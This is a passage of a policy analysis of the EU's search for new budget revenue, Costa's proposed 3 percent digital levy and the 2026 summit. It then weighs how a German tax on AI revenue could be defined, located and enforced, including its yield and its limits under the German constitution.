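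The EU wants new sources of revenue mainly because of its debt. It borrowed to finance NextGenerationEU, its pandemic recovery programme, and between 2028 and 2058 it must repay the part it gave out as grants. The Commission expects interest and repayment to cost about 24 billion euros a year in the next budget period. Without new revenue, governments would have to contribute more or spend less on farming, poorer regions or defence.

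Members of the European Parliament want new own resources to bring in around 60 billion euros a year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU long-term budget*. They also want a substitute for any source that governments reject, and name levies on digital services, online gambling and gains from crypto-assets as possibilities.

The spending plan and the revenue sources, known as own resources, require separate decisions, as a timeline by the German association Netzwerk EBD (2025) shows. Parliament must consent to the spending plan but need only be consulted on own resources. Governments must agree on both unanimously, and each country must then approve the decision on own resources under its own constitution. In Germany, this requires a vote in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat.

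### The digital levy shelved in 2021

The EU had already tried once to fund its budget with a digital levy. In December 2020, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed that the Commission would propose one by June 2021, to be introduced by 2023. The Commission considered an additional profit tax on companies with certain digital activities, a tax on their digital revenue, and a tax on digital transactions between businesses.

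The European Commission put its plan for a digital levy on hold on 12 July 2021, before publishing a bill. More than 130 countries had just agreed on the outline of a global tax reform, and Janet Yellen, then the US treasury secretary, had urged the EU not to endanger it with a new levy.

In December 2021, the Commission proposed an own resource that depended on the global reform. Pillar One of that reform would let market countries tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals. Member states would have paid the EU an amount equal to 15 percent of the profits newly assigned to them. The EU had given up its own levy before the reform was certain, and because Pillar One has not taken effect, it has received no revenue from either.

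### CORE, a charge on every large company

The Commission did not return to a digital levy when it opened the current negotiations. Its package of 16 July 2025, described in the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), contained a draft decision on own resources. One of the five new sources the Commission suggested was the Corporate Resource for Europe (CORE), under which companies with an annual net turnover of at least 100 million euros would have paid a fixed sum each year, whatever they sold.

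| Annual net turnover | Yearly charge | Charge as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million to under €250 million | €100,000 | 0.04% to 0.1% |
| €250 million to under €500 million | €250,000 | 0.05% to 0.1% |
| €500 million to under €750 million | €500,000 | 0.07% to 0.1% |
| €750 million or more | €750,000 | 0.1% or less |

The Commission expected CORE to raise about 6.8 billion euros a year. It would have been easy to administer, since tax offices would not have needed to define a digital service or locate its users. But the charge did not depend on profit and stopped rising at 750 million euros of turnover. A machine builder with sales of 100 million euros and a profit of 3 million would have paid 3.3 percent of its profit, while a technology group with sales of 100 billion and a profit of 30 billion would have paid 0.0025 percent.

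This was particularly unattractive for Germany, which has many medium-sized industrial companies, and the federal government rejected CORE as soon as the Commission presented it. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* reports that the charge was dropped from the compromise because resistance was too great. In the article, Trautvetter, who supports taxing technology groups more heavily, says CORE was very badly designed and "rightly had no chance".

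For much of 2026, it was unclear whether a digital tax would replace CORE. Cyprus, which chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of the year, presented the first draft with figures on 11 June. The draft cut the Commission's total by about 2 percent but did not mention Parliament's ideas for levies on crypto-assets, online gambling and large digital companies, according to eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*. Euronews' *Brussels goes back to the drawing board on Europe-wide taxes* (2026) reported that by 21 October Costa had taken over the negotiations and new EU-wide taxes were among the biggest unsolved problems.

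### What Costa proposed

Costa's draft, Council document ST 15692/2026, repeats the main terms of the Commission's 2018 proposal: a 3 percent tax on net revenue from online advertising, intermediation and user data, for companies with at least 750 million euros of revenue worldwide and 50 million in the EU. Sky TG24's *Ue, Costa propone tassa digitale del 3% per il nuovo bilancio* (2026) gives the same rate, services and thresholds.

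Press reports differ on what counts towards the 50 million euros. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) refers to revenue from digital services in the EU, which would match the Commission's 2018 draft, while others mention revenue in the EU without specifying digital services. A supermarket chain that earns a few million euros from advertising on its website would owe the tax on that income if all sales counted, but not if only digital revenue did.

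In the draft, which is not itself a tax law, Costa asks the Commission and the Council to start work on a directive and, if possible, to agree on it in 2027. The directive would have to contain everything a tax office needs, including a sourcing rule. The Commission's 2018 draft is an obvious starting point for that rule.

The request itself is provisional because it is part of a draft "negotiating box", a document that lists the open issues in the budget talks and possible solutions. The Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2025) describes the purpose of the first such draft for this budget, published in December 2025, as to identify issues and help the discussion, not to conclude it. Costa's version goes further by proposing a compromise, but it binds no government until all 27 accept the whole package.

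Costa expects the tax to raise 5 billion euros a year, which is plausible. France, with about 16 percent of the EU's economic output, collected about 750 million euros from its own 3 percent tax in 2024. Scaling that up gives about 4.7 billion euros for the EU, and the market is growing.

In September, Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026) had reported a much higher estimate of up to 25 billion euros a year. Costa's 3 percent tax would need taxable revenue of about 167 billion euros to yield 5 billion. Raising 25 billion would take a rate of 15 percent on the same revenue, or a much wider base.

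Over seven years, the tax would bring in 35 billion euros, or about 2 percent of the 1.78 trillion euros that Costa wants the EU to spend. It would not quite replace CORE and would provide only a twelfth of the annual sum Parliament wants from new sources. The tax alone therefore cannot settle the leaders' main dispute, which was over the size of the budget.

### The summit of 26 and 27 November

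Costa had tried to win over the governments that wanted to spend less. His draft cut the Commission's proposed budget by nearly 200 billion euros, or 10 percent, reduced funding for poorer regions and slowed the repayment of debt, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). The draft budget was still about a quarter larger than current spending, according to The Irish Times' *António Costa revives EU digital tax proposal in bid to reach agreement* (2026).

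Parliament's negotiators rejected the proposed budget as too small. According to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026), they calculated that it came to 0.97 percent of the EU's GNI, excluding NextGenerationEU borrowing costs, compared with the 1.11 percent agreed in 2020 for the current budget. The budget can grow in euros and still shrink as a share of GNI, because prices and incomes have risen since 2020.

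The leaders met in Brussels on 26 November to discuss the budget, financing for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank (European Council, 2026). Merz arrived demanding further cuts. Germany, the Netherlands, Austria, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Belgium, which all pay more into the budget than they receive, call themselves the "Sensible Seven" and want a smaller total. Many southern and eastern countries oppose further cuts. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, said she would not sign a budget in which Italy paid more to get less, and that the leaders were "light years" from a deal.

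Costa had planned two days of talks but ended them shortly after midnight. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* blames Merz for letting the summit collapse and leaving early because the cuts did not go far enough. ZDFheute's *EU-Sondergipfel abgebrochen* (2026) describes a joint decision. Merz told reporters that evening that the leaders knew they would not reach a result and had agreed not to continue on Friday morning. Merz did leave early, as did everyone else. The second account is more convincing because it includes Costa closing the meeting and describes several governments as unwilling to compromise.

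The digital tax fared better than the budget. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said after the meeting that the tax had "broad support" and that she saw good prospects for a package of new own resources, according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said France had supported the idea since 2018 and that Europe had every right to introduce it. *Politico* (2026), the Belarusian news site Charter 97's summary of a Politico report, names Google, Meta and Amazon as companies that might have to pay.

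Germany's position also appears to have changed. Politico reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the German government had indicated it was open to a digital tax. No minister has publicly committed Germany to one. Weimer's office said only that it had noted the EU's ideas for new revenue and would examine them without deciding the outcome in advance.

Being open to the tax is compatible with Merz's objection to the budget. A country that pays a large share of the GNI contributions benefits when another source replaces some of them, but it benefits less if the other governments treat the new money as a reason to spend more.

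Siegfried Mureșan, a Romanian conservative and one of Parliament's budget negotiators, gave another reason for the new mood in Europe. He said American trade threats had become less likely after Donald Trump's party did badly in the midterm elections. However, Trump had threatened 100 percent tariffs over digital taxes as recently as June (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

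The tax needs unanimous approval, so broad support is not enough. It failed in 2019 even though, by a French official's count, only four governments opposed it in principle. Three of them, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, now belong to the Sensible Seven and have a new reason to accept the tax, because it could lower their contributions.

Ireland, the fourth, still has much to lose. With roughly 2 percent of the EU's GNI, it would save about 100 million euros a year on its contributions. But if large groups deducted half of the 5 billion from their Irish profits, which are taxed at 15 percent, Ireland would lose about 375 million in profit tax. Costa would probably have to offer Ireland something else in the budget to compensate. That is easier in a negotiation about nearly 1.8 trillion euros than it was among finance ministers discussing a single tax.

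There was no agreement by 4 December. EconoTimes still described the tax as a draft that day and reported criticism from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American pressure group. ZDF's Brussels correspondent, Andreas Stamm, had said after the summit that the aim was a budget deal by Christmas. Under Netzwerk EBD's timeline, leaders have until the summer of 2027 to agree, so that the budget can take effect on 1 January 2028.

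### Whether national digital taxes would have to end

The directive would have to decide what happens to the taxes that Austria, France, Italy and Spain already collect. Member states could let them continue alongside the EU tax, limit them to other kinds of revenue or abolish them. The 2018 Franco-German declaration would have let governments keep broader taxes of their own.

If countries kept their national taxes alongside the EU tax, a platform would owe 6 percent on its advertising revenue in France and 8 percent in Austria. Companies would object to paying twice on the same revenue, and the EU would lose the single set of rules that is one of the main advantages of a common tax. If the national taxes ended, four governments would lose the revenue they now collect from them. Lower contributions to the EU budget could make up for this, as the table shows. The table assumes that the EU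 tax raises 5 billion euros, that EU spending does not change and that countries share the saving in proportion to their economic output.

| | National digital tax given up (million euros a year) | Saving on the EU contribution (million euros a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0 | 1,200 |
| France | 750 | 800 |
| Italy | 450 | 600 |
| Spain | 300 | 450 |
| Austria | 137 | 135 |

On these assumptions, none of the four countries would lose much. Germany would gain the most because it has no such tax to give up, which may help explain its reported change of mind. If the EU instead spent the extra money, France would lose 750 million euros in national revenue without paying any less to Brussels, though it would receive a share of the additional spending.

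How the EU tax would interact with a German one depends on which German tax is meant. Weimer's platform levy, if it followed the Austrian model, would apply to the same advertising revenue as the EU tax. At his proposed rate of 10 percent, platforms would owe 13 percent in total. A directive that reserved this revenue for the EU could also rule out the levy. The two plans would compete politically as well, since the EU tax would take money from the platforms without giving any to German media.

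An AI revenue tax would overlap much less with the proposed EU tax. Costa's draft covers three kinds of revenue, and chatbot subscriptions and paid access to AI models are not among them, so Germany could probably tax these separately unless the directive forbade all other digital taxes. The two taxes would overlap if an AI company sold advertising or operated a marketplace. Negotiators could add AI services while they write the directive, but a wider tax base would give hesitant governments another reason to object.

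### Who would keep the money and whether it could pay for retraining

German tax offices might collect the German part of an EU tax, but they would have to pass the money on to the EU. Germany has just under a fifth of the EU's population, so if the 5 billion euros were divided by number of users, its part would be roughly 930 million. If countries could keep a quarter to cover their costs, as they do with customs duties, about 230 million would stay in Germany.

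The EU could not easily reserve its share for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Under the current decision on own resources, revenue from every source finances the EU's spending as a whole. Governments would have to change that principle, or agree separately to spend more on training.

The EU pays for training through the European Social Fund Plus, which provides Germany with about 6.5 billion euros from 2021 to 2027. German authorities choose the projects within EU rules and could use such money for retraining in the next budget period too. But the amount depends on the spending side of the budget, where Costa has proposed cuts to regional funding and Merz wants deeper cuts. Germany could therefore help create a new tax on technology companies and still receive less EU money for retraining.

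The lower GNI contribution offers a more direct way to fund retraining. If it saved Germany 1.2 billion euros a year, the federal government could spend that sum on retraining without EU approval. This is more than the roughly 930 million euros Germany would collect from a national tax with the same rate, base and sourcing rule, because Germany's share of the EU's income is larger than its share of the users.

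The saving would be hard to see in the federal budget, however. It would appear as a smaller transfer to the EU than Germany would otherwise have made, and the transfer may still be larger than today's if total EU spending rises. The finance minister would have no separate revenue from technology companies, and every other ministry could claim the same 1.2 billion. To reserve the money for retraining, as Wildberger wanted in October, Germany would have to pass a law.

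The EU talks also give the coalition a reason to postpone its own decision, since a common European tax would largely provide the international coordination that Wildberger's ministry demanded in 2025. Even if governments agree on a directive in 2027, they will need time to turn it into national law, so the first payments are unlikely before 2028. The interim national tax that the Greens want would avoid this wait.

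## What a German AI revenue tax would cover, who would pay and how sales would be located

Costa's EU tax would not cover chatbot subscriptions or paid access to AI models, so Germany would need its own definition of AI revenue to tax them. Wildberger's phrase "the extremely high revenue from this technology" could refer to any of five things.

| Possible tax base | Example | Who would owe the tax |
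|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI models and chatbots | A ChatGPT subscription | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral |
| Sales of software with AI built in | An office package with a writing assistant | Most software companies |
| Advertising beside AI answers | A hotel's advertisement under a chatbot's travel tips | Google, OpenAI |
| All revenue of AI companies | Everything OpenAI sells | Whichever companies the law classes as AI companies |
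| Gains from using AI | An insurer's savings on claims staff | Potentially any business |

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, business products, advertising and APIs. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, and the customer pays according to use. A tax on sales of models and chatbots would cover all of these except advertising.

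If the tax covered all revenue of AI companies, the tax office would not have to separate AI sales from other sales, but the law would have to define an AI company. If the law required more than half of a company's revenue to come from AI, OpenAI would owe the tax and Microsoft would not, even though Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. If any AI sales were enough, Microsoft would owe 3 percent of all its German revenue, including what it earns from video games. That would be 351 million dollars on revenue of 11.7 billion dollars.

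Defining the tax by technology is no easier. SPD Berlin-Mitte's *Einführung einer Besteuerung von Technologien des Maschinellen Lernens zur Sicherung sozioökonomischer Gerechtigkeit* (2023), a motion from a local party branch, asked for a tax on machine learning and associated technologies. Spam filters, route planners and credit card fraud checks use machine learning, so such a tax would also cover companies that most people don't think of as selling AI.

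### Existing tax bases applied to AI products

The Commission's 2018 draft and the Austrian law are the obvious texts for Germany to copy. The table applies them to six AI products and compares both texts with a tax designed for sales of AI models and chatbots. The results for the 2018 draft also apply to Costa's proposal, which covers the same three categories of revenue.

| Product | 2018 EU draft | Austrian tax | Tax on AI sales |
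|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus subscription | No | No | Yes |
| Model access bought by a German software firm | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot licences | No | No | Yes, though the price may need splitting |
| Advertising beside an answer from Google's Gemini | Yes | Yes | Only if the law includes advertising |
| A company's contract with Mistral | No | No | Yes, if Mistral is above the size threshold |
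| Open-weight model run in-house | No | No | No |

The 2018 draft would not cover a ChatGPT subscription, because a chatbot connects each user with a model, not with other users, and because the draft excludes programs the operator supplies itself. Model access, Copilot and the Mistral contract would be exempt for the same reasons.

Chatbots fit the theory behind the 2018 draft rather well, because if a company trains its next model on people's conversations, those people help to create something it can sell. But the draft taxed user data only when it was sold, so a chatbot company that doesn't sell its users' conversations would owe nothing on them.

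The European Parliament proposed amendments that would have broadened the tax base to include the processing of user data and the supply of digital content, such as video. A chatbot subscription might have counted as digital content, though a court would probably have had to decide whether an answer written on request counts as content in the way a film does. The amendments did not bind the governments, which never adopted the tax.

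Advertising is the only kind of AI revenue that the older laws cover. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in Germany and 30 other European markets on 24 August 2026. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *OpenAI startet Werbegeschäft in Deutschland und Europa* reports that they appear below the chatbot's answer. Only users of the free version and Go, the cheapest subscription, see them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

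A German copy of the Austrian tax would apply to OpenAI's advertising revenue but not to its subscription fees. OpenAI shows advertisements to free users and to Go subscribers, who pay just under 7 euros a month. Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay just under 23 and just under 229 euros a month, see no advertisements, so OpenAI would not owe this tax on the revenue from them.

Even ChatGPT's advertising may go untaxed for a while because of the size thresholds. At the end of August, a week after the European launch, it was earning revenue at an annual rate of 1 billion dollars worldwide. To owe the Austrian tax, OpenAI would have to earn 25 million euros a year from advertising in Austria, nearly 3 percent of the worldwide figure from a country with about 0.1 percent of the world's population. Google is already far above the threshold and would owe the same tax on an advertisement beside a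 Gemini answer as on one beside a list of links.

If Germany set a threshold of 750 million euros in worldwide revenue, as the Commission did, Mistral would be exempt until its revenue exceeded that figure. A group the size of SAP, Germany's largest software company, would have to pay from the start.

A company can avoid every version of the tax on sales by running an open-weight model itself. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. A manufacturer that runs the model on its own servers buys chips and electricity but no AI service, so there is no sale to tax. If it rents a server, the cloud company sells it computing power, which is probably not an AI service either. But if it pays the same cloud company for each request to the same model, it probably is buying an AI service. Few companies would change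 their contracts to avoid a 3 percent tax, but many would at 35 percent, the rate needed to replace lost social contributions in the earlier example of an employee whose work AI takes over.

### Software with AI built in

AI revenue is hard to separate from other software revenue when the two are sold together. If a company buys Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, as a separately priced extra, the taxable amount is on the invoice. If Microsoft instead includes Copilot in an office package and raises the monthly price from 10 to 13 euros, the tax office could reasonably tax the 3-euro increase, the full 13 euros, or an amount in between based on how much customers use the assistant. A 3 percent tax would come to 9 cents a month on the increase or 39 cents on the full price.

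A company that sells a word processor with an AI assistant decides how to divide the price between them, and a tax on AI revenue would give it a reason to charge more for the word processor and less for the assistant. German auditors would regularly have to check such divisions, and they would have no earlier price without AI for comparison if a new program included AI from the start.

A much broader tax base would avoid the problem. The Commission's other 2018 proposal, on taxing profits, defined digital services as those delivered over the internet whose supply is "essentially automated and involving minimal human intervention", according to the text on EU Monitor, a legislation-tracking website. EU VAT law uses almost the same words, so sellers already have experience deciding which of their services meet the definition. A chatbot, an API and an office package would all qualify, whether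 or not they used AI.

This is probably the most workable definition, but it would also cover film streaming, computer games and online storage. Germany would then have a general tax on digital services, and the jobs that AI replaces could hardly justify all of it.

### Taxing companies that use AI

Prien spoke of taxing the value that AI generates, and the SPD group spoke of productivity gains. Both phrases suggest a tax on the companies that use AI. To tax an insurer's gain from AI directly, for example, the tax office would need to know what profit the insurer would have made without AI. Accounts do not show that figure, and the insurer's profit also depends on interest rates, storms and competitors.

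A seven-page version of the SPD draft from early September, reported in Unternehmen-Heute's *SPD-Fraktion diskutiert Übergewinnsteuer auf KI-Konzerne*, called for further "sources of income and value creation" to help fund social insurance. Its examples were profits from AI-related productivity gains, a possible "AI dividend" and a larger contribution from capital income. Matthias Miersch, who leads the SPD's parliamentary group, said its members would also discuss an excess-profits tax on AI companies with profits above a certain threshold.

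The group seems to have given the idea less prominence afterwards. Its summary of the adopted paper, in *Für zukunftsfeste Arbeit und ein krisenfestes Land* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2026), mentions co-determination, data protection and training, but no tax.

The phrase "sources of value creation" points to the *Wertschöpfungsabgabe*, an old Social Democratic idea for a levy on value added. Employers would pay social contributions on all the value they add to the goods and services they buy, including profits and interest as well as wages.

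Herbert Ehrenberg, the Social Democratic labour minister, started the German debate about what was then called a "machine tax" in the late 1970s. Alfred Dallinger, then Austria's social affairs minister, took up the idea in 1983, according to *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung* (Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues, 2016). Wages' share of national income had begun to fall in both countries, and politicians feared that contributions based on wages would no longer pay for pensions and health care. Some 45 years later, the SPD is making the same argument about AI that was then made about industrial machinery.

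A company can calculate its value added by subtracting the goods and services it buys from the value of its output, or by adding up its wages, profits, interest, rents and depreciation (the yearly loss in value of its equipment). This total is gross value added. Net value added excludes depreciation, so taxing net rather than gross value added reduces the burden on companies that invest heavily.

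Most Austrian models used gross value added as the base and aimed to collect the same total as before. The rate could be lower because gross value added is larger than wages alone. Schratzenstaller and colleagues cite a study for 2005 in which an 11.6 percent levy on gross value added replaced employers' contributions and payroll taxes of 29.3 percent. The table applies both rates to an invented company with 8 million euros of wages and 2 million of profit, interest and depreciation. The company then automates work that cost it 3 million euros in wages.

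| | Contributions on wages (29.3%) | Levy on value added (11.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | €2.34 million | €1.16 million |
| After, if the company keeps the 3 million as profit | €1.47 million | €1.16 million |
| After, if it spends the 3 million on AI services | €1.47 million | €0.81 million |

The levy works as its supporters hope if the company keeps the savings. If it pays an AI supplier instead, its value added falls, because a subscription is a purchased service, and the levy falls too. If the supplier is abroad, Germany gets nothing from the 3 million euros. A gross levy would also charge a company more for running AI on its own servers, because their depreciation, unlike a foreign subscription, counts as value added. This is a drawback for a government that wants Germany to develop its own technology. At 11.6 percent, the difference is 116,000 euros a year for every million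 euros of depreciation.

The levy would also burden many companies that have little to do with AI. In the Austrian models, farming, energy companies, banks and insurers would have paid more because they use more capital per worker, while manufacturing, hotels and construction would have paid less.

Cornelißen's proposed "automation levy" is a stricter version. It would set a higher rate for companies with high profits relative to their staff costs, and let them deduct spending on retraining. The tax-free allowance would depend on turnover or value added, not the number of employees, so that a law firm could not become exempt by cutting its staff from 60 to 20. Cornelißen would also measure profits across whole corporate groups and average them over several years to make them harder to shift. These safeguards are sensible, but a pharmaceutical company with a valuable patent and few staff would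 still pay the higher rate even if it had automated nothing.

The evidence on the levy's economic effects is thin. A 2017 study for the labour ministry predicted that the levy would raise employment in the short run by making labour cheaper relative to capital, but could later harm competitiveness, productivity and growth. It tended to favour indirect taxes if the state wanted capital to contribute more. A simulation by Huchzermeier and Rürup for a pensions institute was more favourable to the levy, and presented it as an option if digital technology destroyed many jobs. The Swiss government saw no need to act.

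Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (2025) summarises all of this and adds that the labour ministry knew of no important new findings since its own study. The research therefore predates ChatGPT. It mostly concerns replacing one source of revenue with another, whereas Wildberger wanted additional money for retraining. A levy that only replaced today's contributions would raise no additional money at first, though it might protect existing revenue if wages later fell.

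### Where an AI sale takes place

A tax on AI sales needs a rule for locating sales, and the choice of rule can matter more than the rate. Suppose a German carmaker pays 30 million euros a year for 100,000 licences for an AI assistant. Employees in Germany use 60,000 of them, and the rest go to factories and offices abroad.

| Sourcing rule | Taxable in Germany | Tax at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Billing address, if the German parent company signs | €30 million | €900,000 |
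| Location of the users | €18 million | €540,000 |
| Billing address, if the American subsidiary signs | €0 | €0 |

The billing address is easy to check, but large customers can choose it. A carmaker whose supplier passed on the 900,000 euros might well ask its American subsidiary to sign the next contract. Germany would also lose revenue when a foreign group buys licences centrally for its German staff, because the sale would count as foreign from the start.

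Counting users solves both problems and is feasible for licences, since a company usually has to assign each one to a person. It is much harder for model access through an API. A German software firm might spend 1 million euros on access and build it into a program whose customers are 80 percent abroad. The whole million is taxable in Germany if the software firm counts as the user, but only 200,000 euros if its customers do. The AI company may be unable to tell where those customers are, because the requests come from the software firm's servers and an IP address would only show the location of a data centre.

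VAT offers a third approach, which sellers already use. For digital services sold to consumers, EU Implementing Regulation 282/2011 normally requires the seller to hold two pieces of evidence of the customer's location that do not contradict each other. They can include:

- the billing address
- the IP address of the device
- the location of the customer's bank
- the country code of the SIM card in the customer's phone

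Small sellers may rely on one piece of evidence of the customer's location. If a woman from Munich buys a subscription on holiday in Spain, her German address and German bank outweigh the Spanish IP address, and the sale counts as German. For consumer subscriptions, this rule is clearly better than the one in the 2018 draft, which relied on the device's location alone. It would cost companies almost nothing because they already collect the evidence.

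The VAT rules help less with business customers. They normally place a service where the customer is established, or at a branch elsewhere if the service is for that branch. To decide which applies, the seller must consider how the customer will use the service, and then the contract, the VAT number and who pays. If the location is still unclear, the seller can use the customer's head office. The carmaker's central contract would probably count entirely as German, much as it would under the billing address rule.

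If the American subsidiary signs the contract and charges the German parent for its 60,000 licences, German VAT still applies to that internal charge. The 2018 draft exempted all sales within a group, and an AI revenue tax with the same exemption would lose the 18 million euros. Germany could tax the internal charge if the original sale went untaxed, but the carmaker, not the AI company, would then owe the tax.

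German tax offices already have some data they could use to check AI tax returns. Suppliers in other EU countries report their service sales to each German business customer under its VAT number, and the one-stop scheme records consumer sales by country. Neither dataset separates AI from other services. An American company that sells directly to German businesses files no such report, but its customers enter the purchases on their own VAT returns under the reverse charge.

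The government could go further and make business customers pay the AI revenue tax themselves, as they account for VAT. The carmaker knows where its 100,000 licences are used, and Germany can enforce a tax against it more easily than against a company in California. But every business that used AI would have to file another return, and the government would find it difficult to present the measure as a tax on technology giants.

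Different rules in different countries could also lead to double taxation. If Germany taxed the carmaker's contract by billing address and France taxed it by user location, the licences of 20,000 French employees, worth 6 million euros a year, would be taxable in both countries.

### Cloud companies and resellers

Many customers buy AI from a company other than its developer. Amazon's cloud service, for example, sells access to models from Anthropic and Mistral, and software firms then sell programs based on those models to their own customers. A tax on every sale would apply more than once to the same service.

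Suppose an AI developer sells access to a German reseller for 80 euros, and the reseller sells it on for 100. At 3 percent, the developer owes 2.40 euros and the reseller 3 euros. Together they owe 5.40 euros, or 5.4 percent of the final price, and a third company in the chain would raise the total further. A large group such as Google that develops models and sells them directly would owe only 3 euros on the same service, so the tax would favour it over a smaller developer that depends on resellers.

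The Austrian tax has a deduction for advertising intermediaries, described in a guide by the Bundesministerium für Finanzen, that would solve this. If a German AI tax had the same deduction, the reseller would owe 60 cents on its margin of 20 euros, and the total tax would again be 3 euros. The deduction is harder to apply if the reseller is a software firm that combines a model with its own code, because the firm would have to show which purchases went into the taxable product.

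Some sales can also escape the tax. If the developer sells to the reseller's Dutch parent company, the first sale counts as Dutch. If the parent's group has less than 750 million euros of revenue, the second sale is exempt from the German tax, so Germany collects nothing from a service that Germans use. A rule based on final users would make the first sale taxable in Germany, provided the reseller told the developer where its customers are. Resellers tend to keep that information to themselves because the developer could use it to approach the customers directly.

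The taxable amount may also depend on how companies record revenue. A cloud company that sells a model in its own name usually records the full 100 euros as revenue, while one that acts as an agent records only its commission. The law would need its own definition of revenue to stop companies from choosing whichever contract lowers their tax.

### Thin margins and losses

A 3 percent tax on sales of 1 billion euros comes to 30 million euros. If the company's profit margin is 5 percent, it earns 50 million euros on those sales, and the tax takes 60 percent of that profit before ordinary profit tax. At a 3 percent margin, the tax takes the entire profit.

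The tax is most likely to hurt resellers, because they keep little of their revenue as profit. The Austrian deduction would help them a great deal. If a reseller with 1 billion euros of sales pays 900 million of it to AI developers that owe the tax themselves, it is taxed only on the remaining 100 million. At 3 percent, it owes 3 million euros, which is 6 percent of a 50 million euro profit.

Anthropic is an example of a developer with large sales and no profit. It had revenue of 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of 567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its net loss of 23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes and is a poor measure of how the business performed. A 3 percent tax on its worldwide sales that quarter would have cost 510 million dollars and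 nearly doubled the operating loss.

A German tax would apply only to German sales. If those sales made up 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue, roughly Germany's share of the world economy, the tax for the quarter would have been about 20 million dollars and would have increased the operating loss by 3.6 percent. The company could absorb that, but it would have owed the full 510 million dollars if every country had imposed the same tax.

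The case also shows why a government might prefer to tax revenue rather than profit. Anthropic's sales rose by about 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, but its operating profit turned into a loss, mainly because of expensive short-term contracts for computing power. A revenue tax would bring in more as sales grew, even when spending wiped out the profit that a profit tax depends on.

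A loss-making company has to pay the tax from investors' money or recover it from customers. Google and Amazon raised their charges when European countries taxed them, and AI companies would probably try the same. Their success would depend on customers' alternatives. A company that can run an open-weight model itself could switch if prices rose, but one that has trained thousands of employees on a particular assistant would find that harder.

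### How much the tax might raise

A rough estimate of how much the tax would raise has to start from AI companies' worldwide sales. The table is based on three assumptions: Germany accounts for 4 percent of those sales, all German sales are taxable and the tax rate is 3 percent.

| | Worldwide revenue per year | German sales at 4% | Tax at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (third quarter of 2026 times four) | $68 billion | $2.7 billion | $82 million |
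| OpenAI (2025) | $13 billion | $520 million | $16 million |
| ChatGPT advertising (rate in August 2026) | $1 billion | $40 million | $1.2 million |

The total is about 100 million dollars a year. The figure for today's market is probably higher, because OpenAI's 2025 sales are out of date and Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI. Some of their sales are resales of the same models, so adding all the companies' sales together would count some revenue twice. The German share is the weakest assumption, and the receipts change in proportion to it.

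Consumer subscriptions provide a second check. If prices include 19 percent VAT, a ChatGPT Plus subscription brings OpenAI about 232 euros a year after VAT, and a 3 percent tax on that would raise 7 euros. A Pro subscription would raise 69 euros and Go about 2 euros. A report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung cites estimates that more than 80 percent of ChatGPT's billion-plus monthly users pay nothing. That leaves about 200 million paying users at most. If 4 percent of them lived in Germany and all had Plus, the tax would raise 56 million euros a year. Many have the cheaper Go, so the real amount is likely to be lower.

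The 100 million dollars would replace the social contributions from fewer than 5,000 jobs at a gross salary of 4,000 euros a month. If retraining cost 10,000 euros a person, it would pay for fewer than 10,000 people a year. Both numbers are small compared with the upheaval in the labour market that Wildberger described.

To raise 1 billion euros at 3 percent, Germany would need taxable sales of 33 billion euros, or about 400 euros per inhabitant. Sales on that scale could come from growth or from a much broader tax base, such as all automated digital services. Anthropic's revenue was 1.4 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2025 and twelve times as much in the same quarter a year later. If German sales grew half as fast for two years, a tax on AI models alone would raise more than Weimer's 10 percent platform levy.

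## Limits in German constitutional law and EU law

In 2017 the German government had to repay about 6.3 billion euros in nuclear fuel tax because the tax was ruled unconstitutional. The ruling limits every new German tax, including any AI revenue tax. EU law also prohibits member states from charging a second VAT, discriminating against companies from other member states or using a tax to subsidise selected companies.

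### The nuclear fuel tax ruling

From 2011 to 2016, power companies owed Germany's nuclear fuel tax when they put new fuel into a reactor and started a chain reaction. The rate was 145 euros per gram of fuel, according to Enerdata's *Germany's Constitutional Court rules nuclear fuel tax unconstitutional*. One operator paid about 96 million euros in 2011 and then sued. The Hamburg Finance Court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the federation had the power to pass the law.

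Article 105 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, determines who may pass tax laws. Article 106 lists types of tax and assigns the revenue from each to a level of government. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 April 2017, 2 BvL 6/13* (2017) treats this list as closed, so neither the federation nor the states may invent a tax of another type. The constitution would not assign the revenue from such a tax, and parliament may not do so by ordinary law. Parliament also may not introduce the tax first and leave the assignment to a later constitutional amendment.

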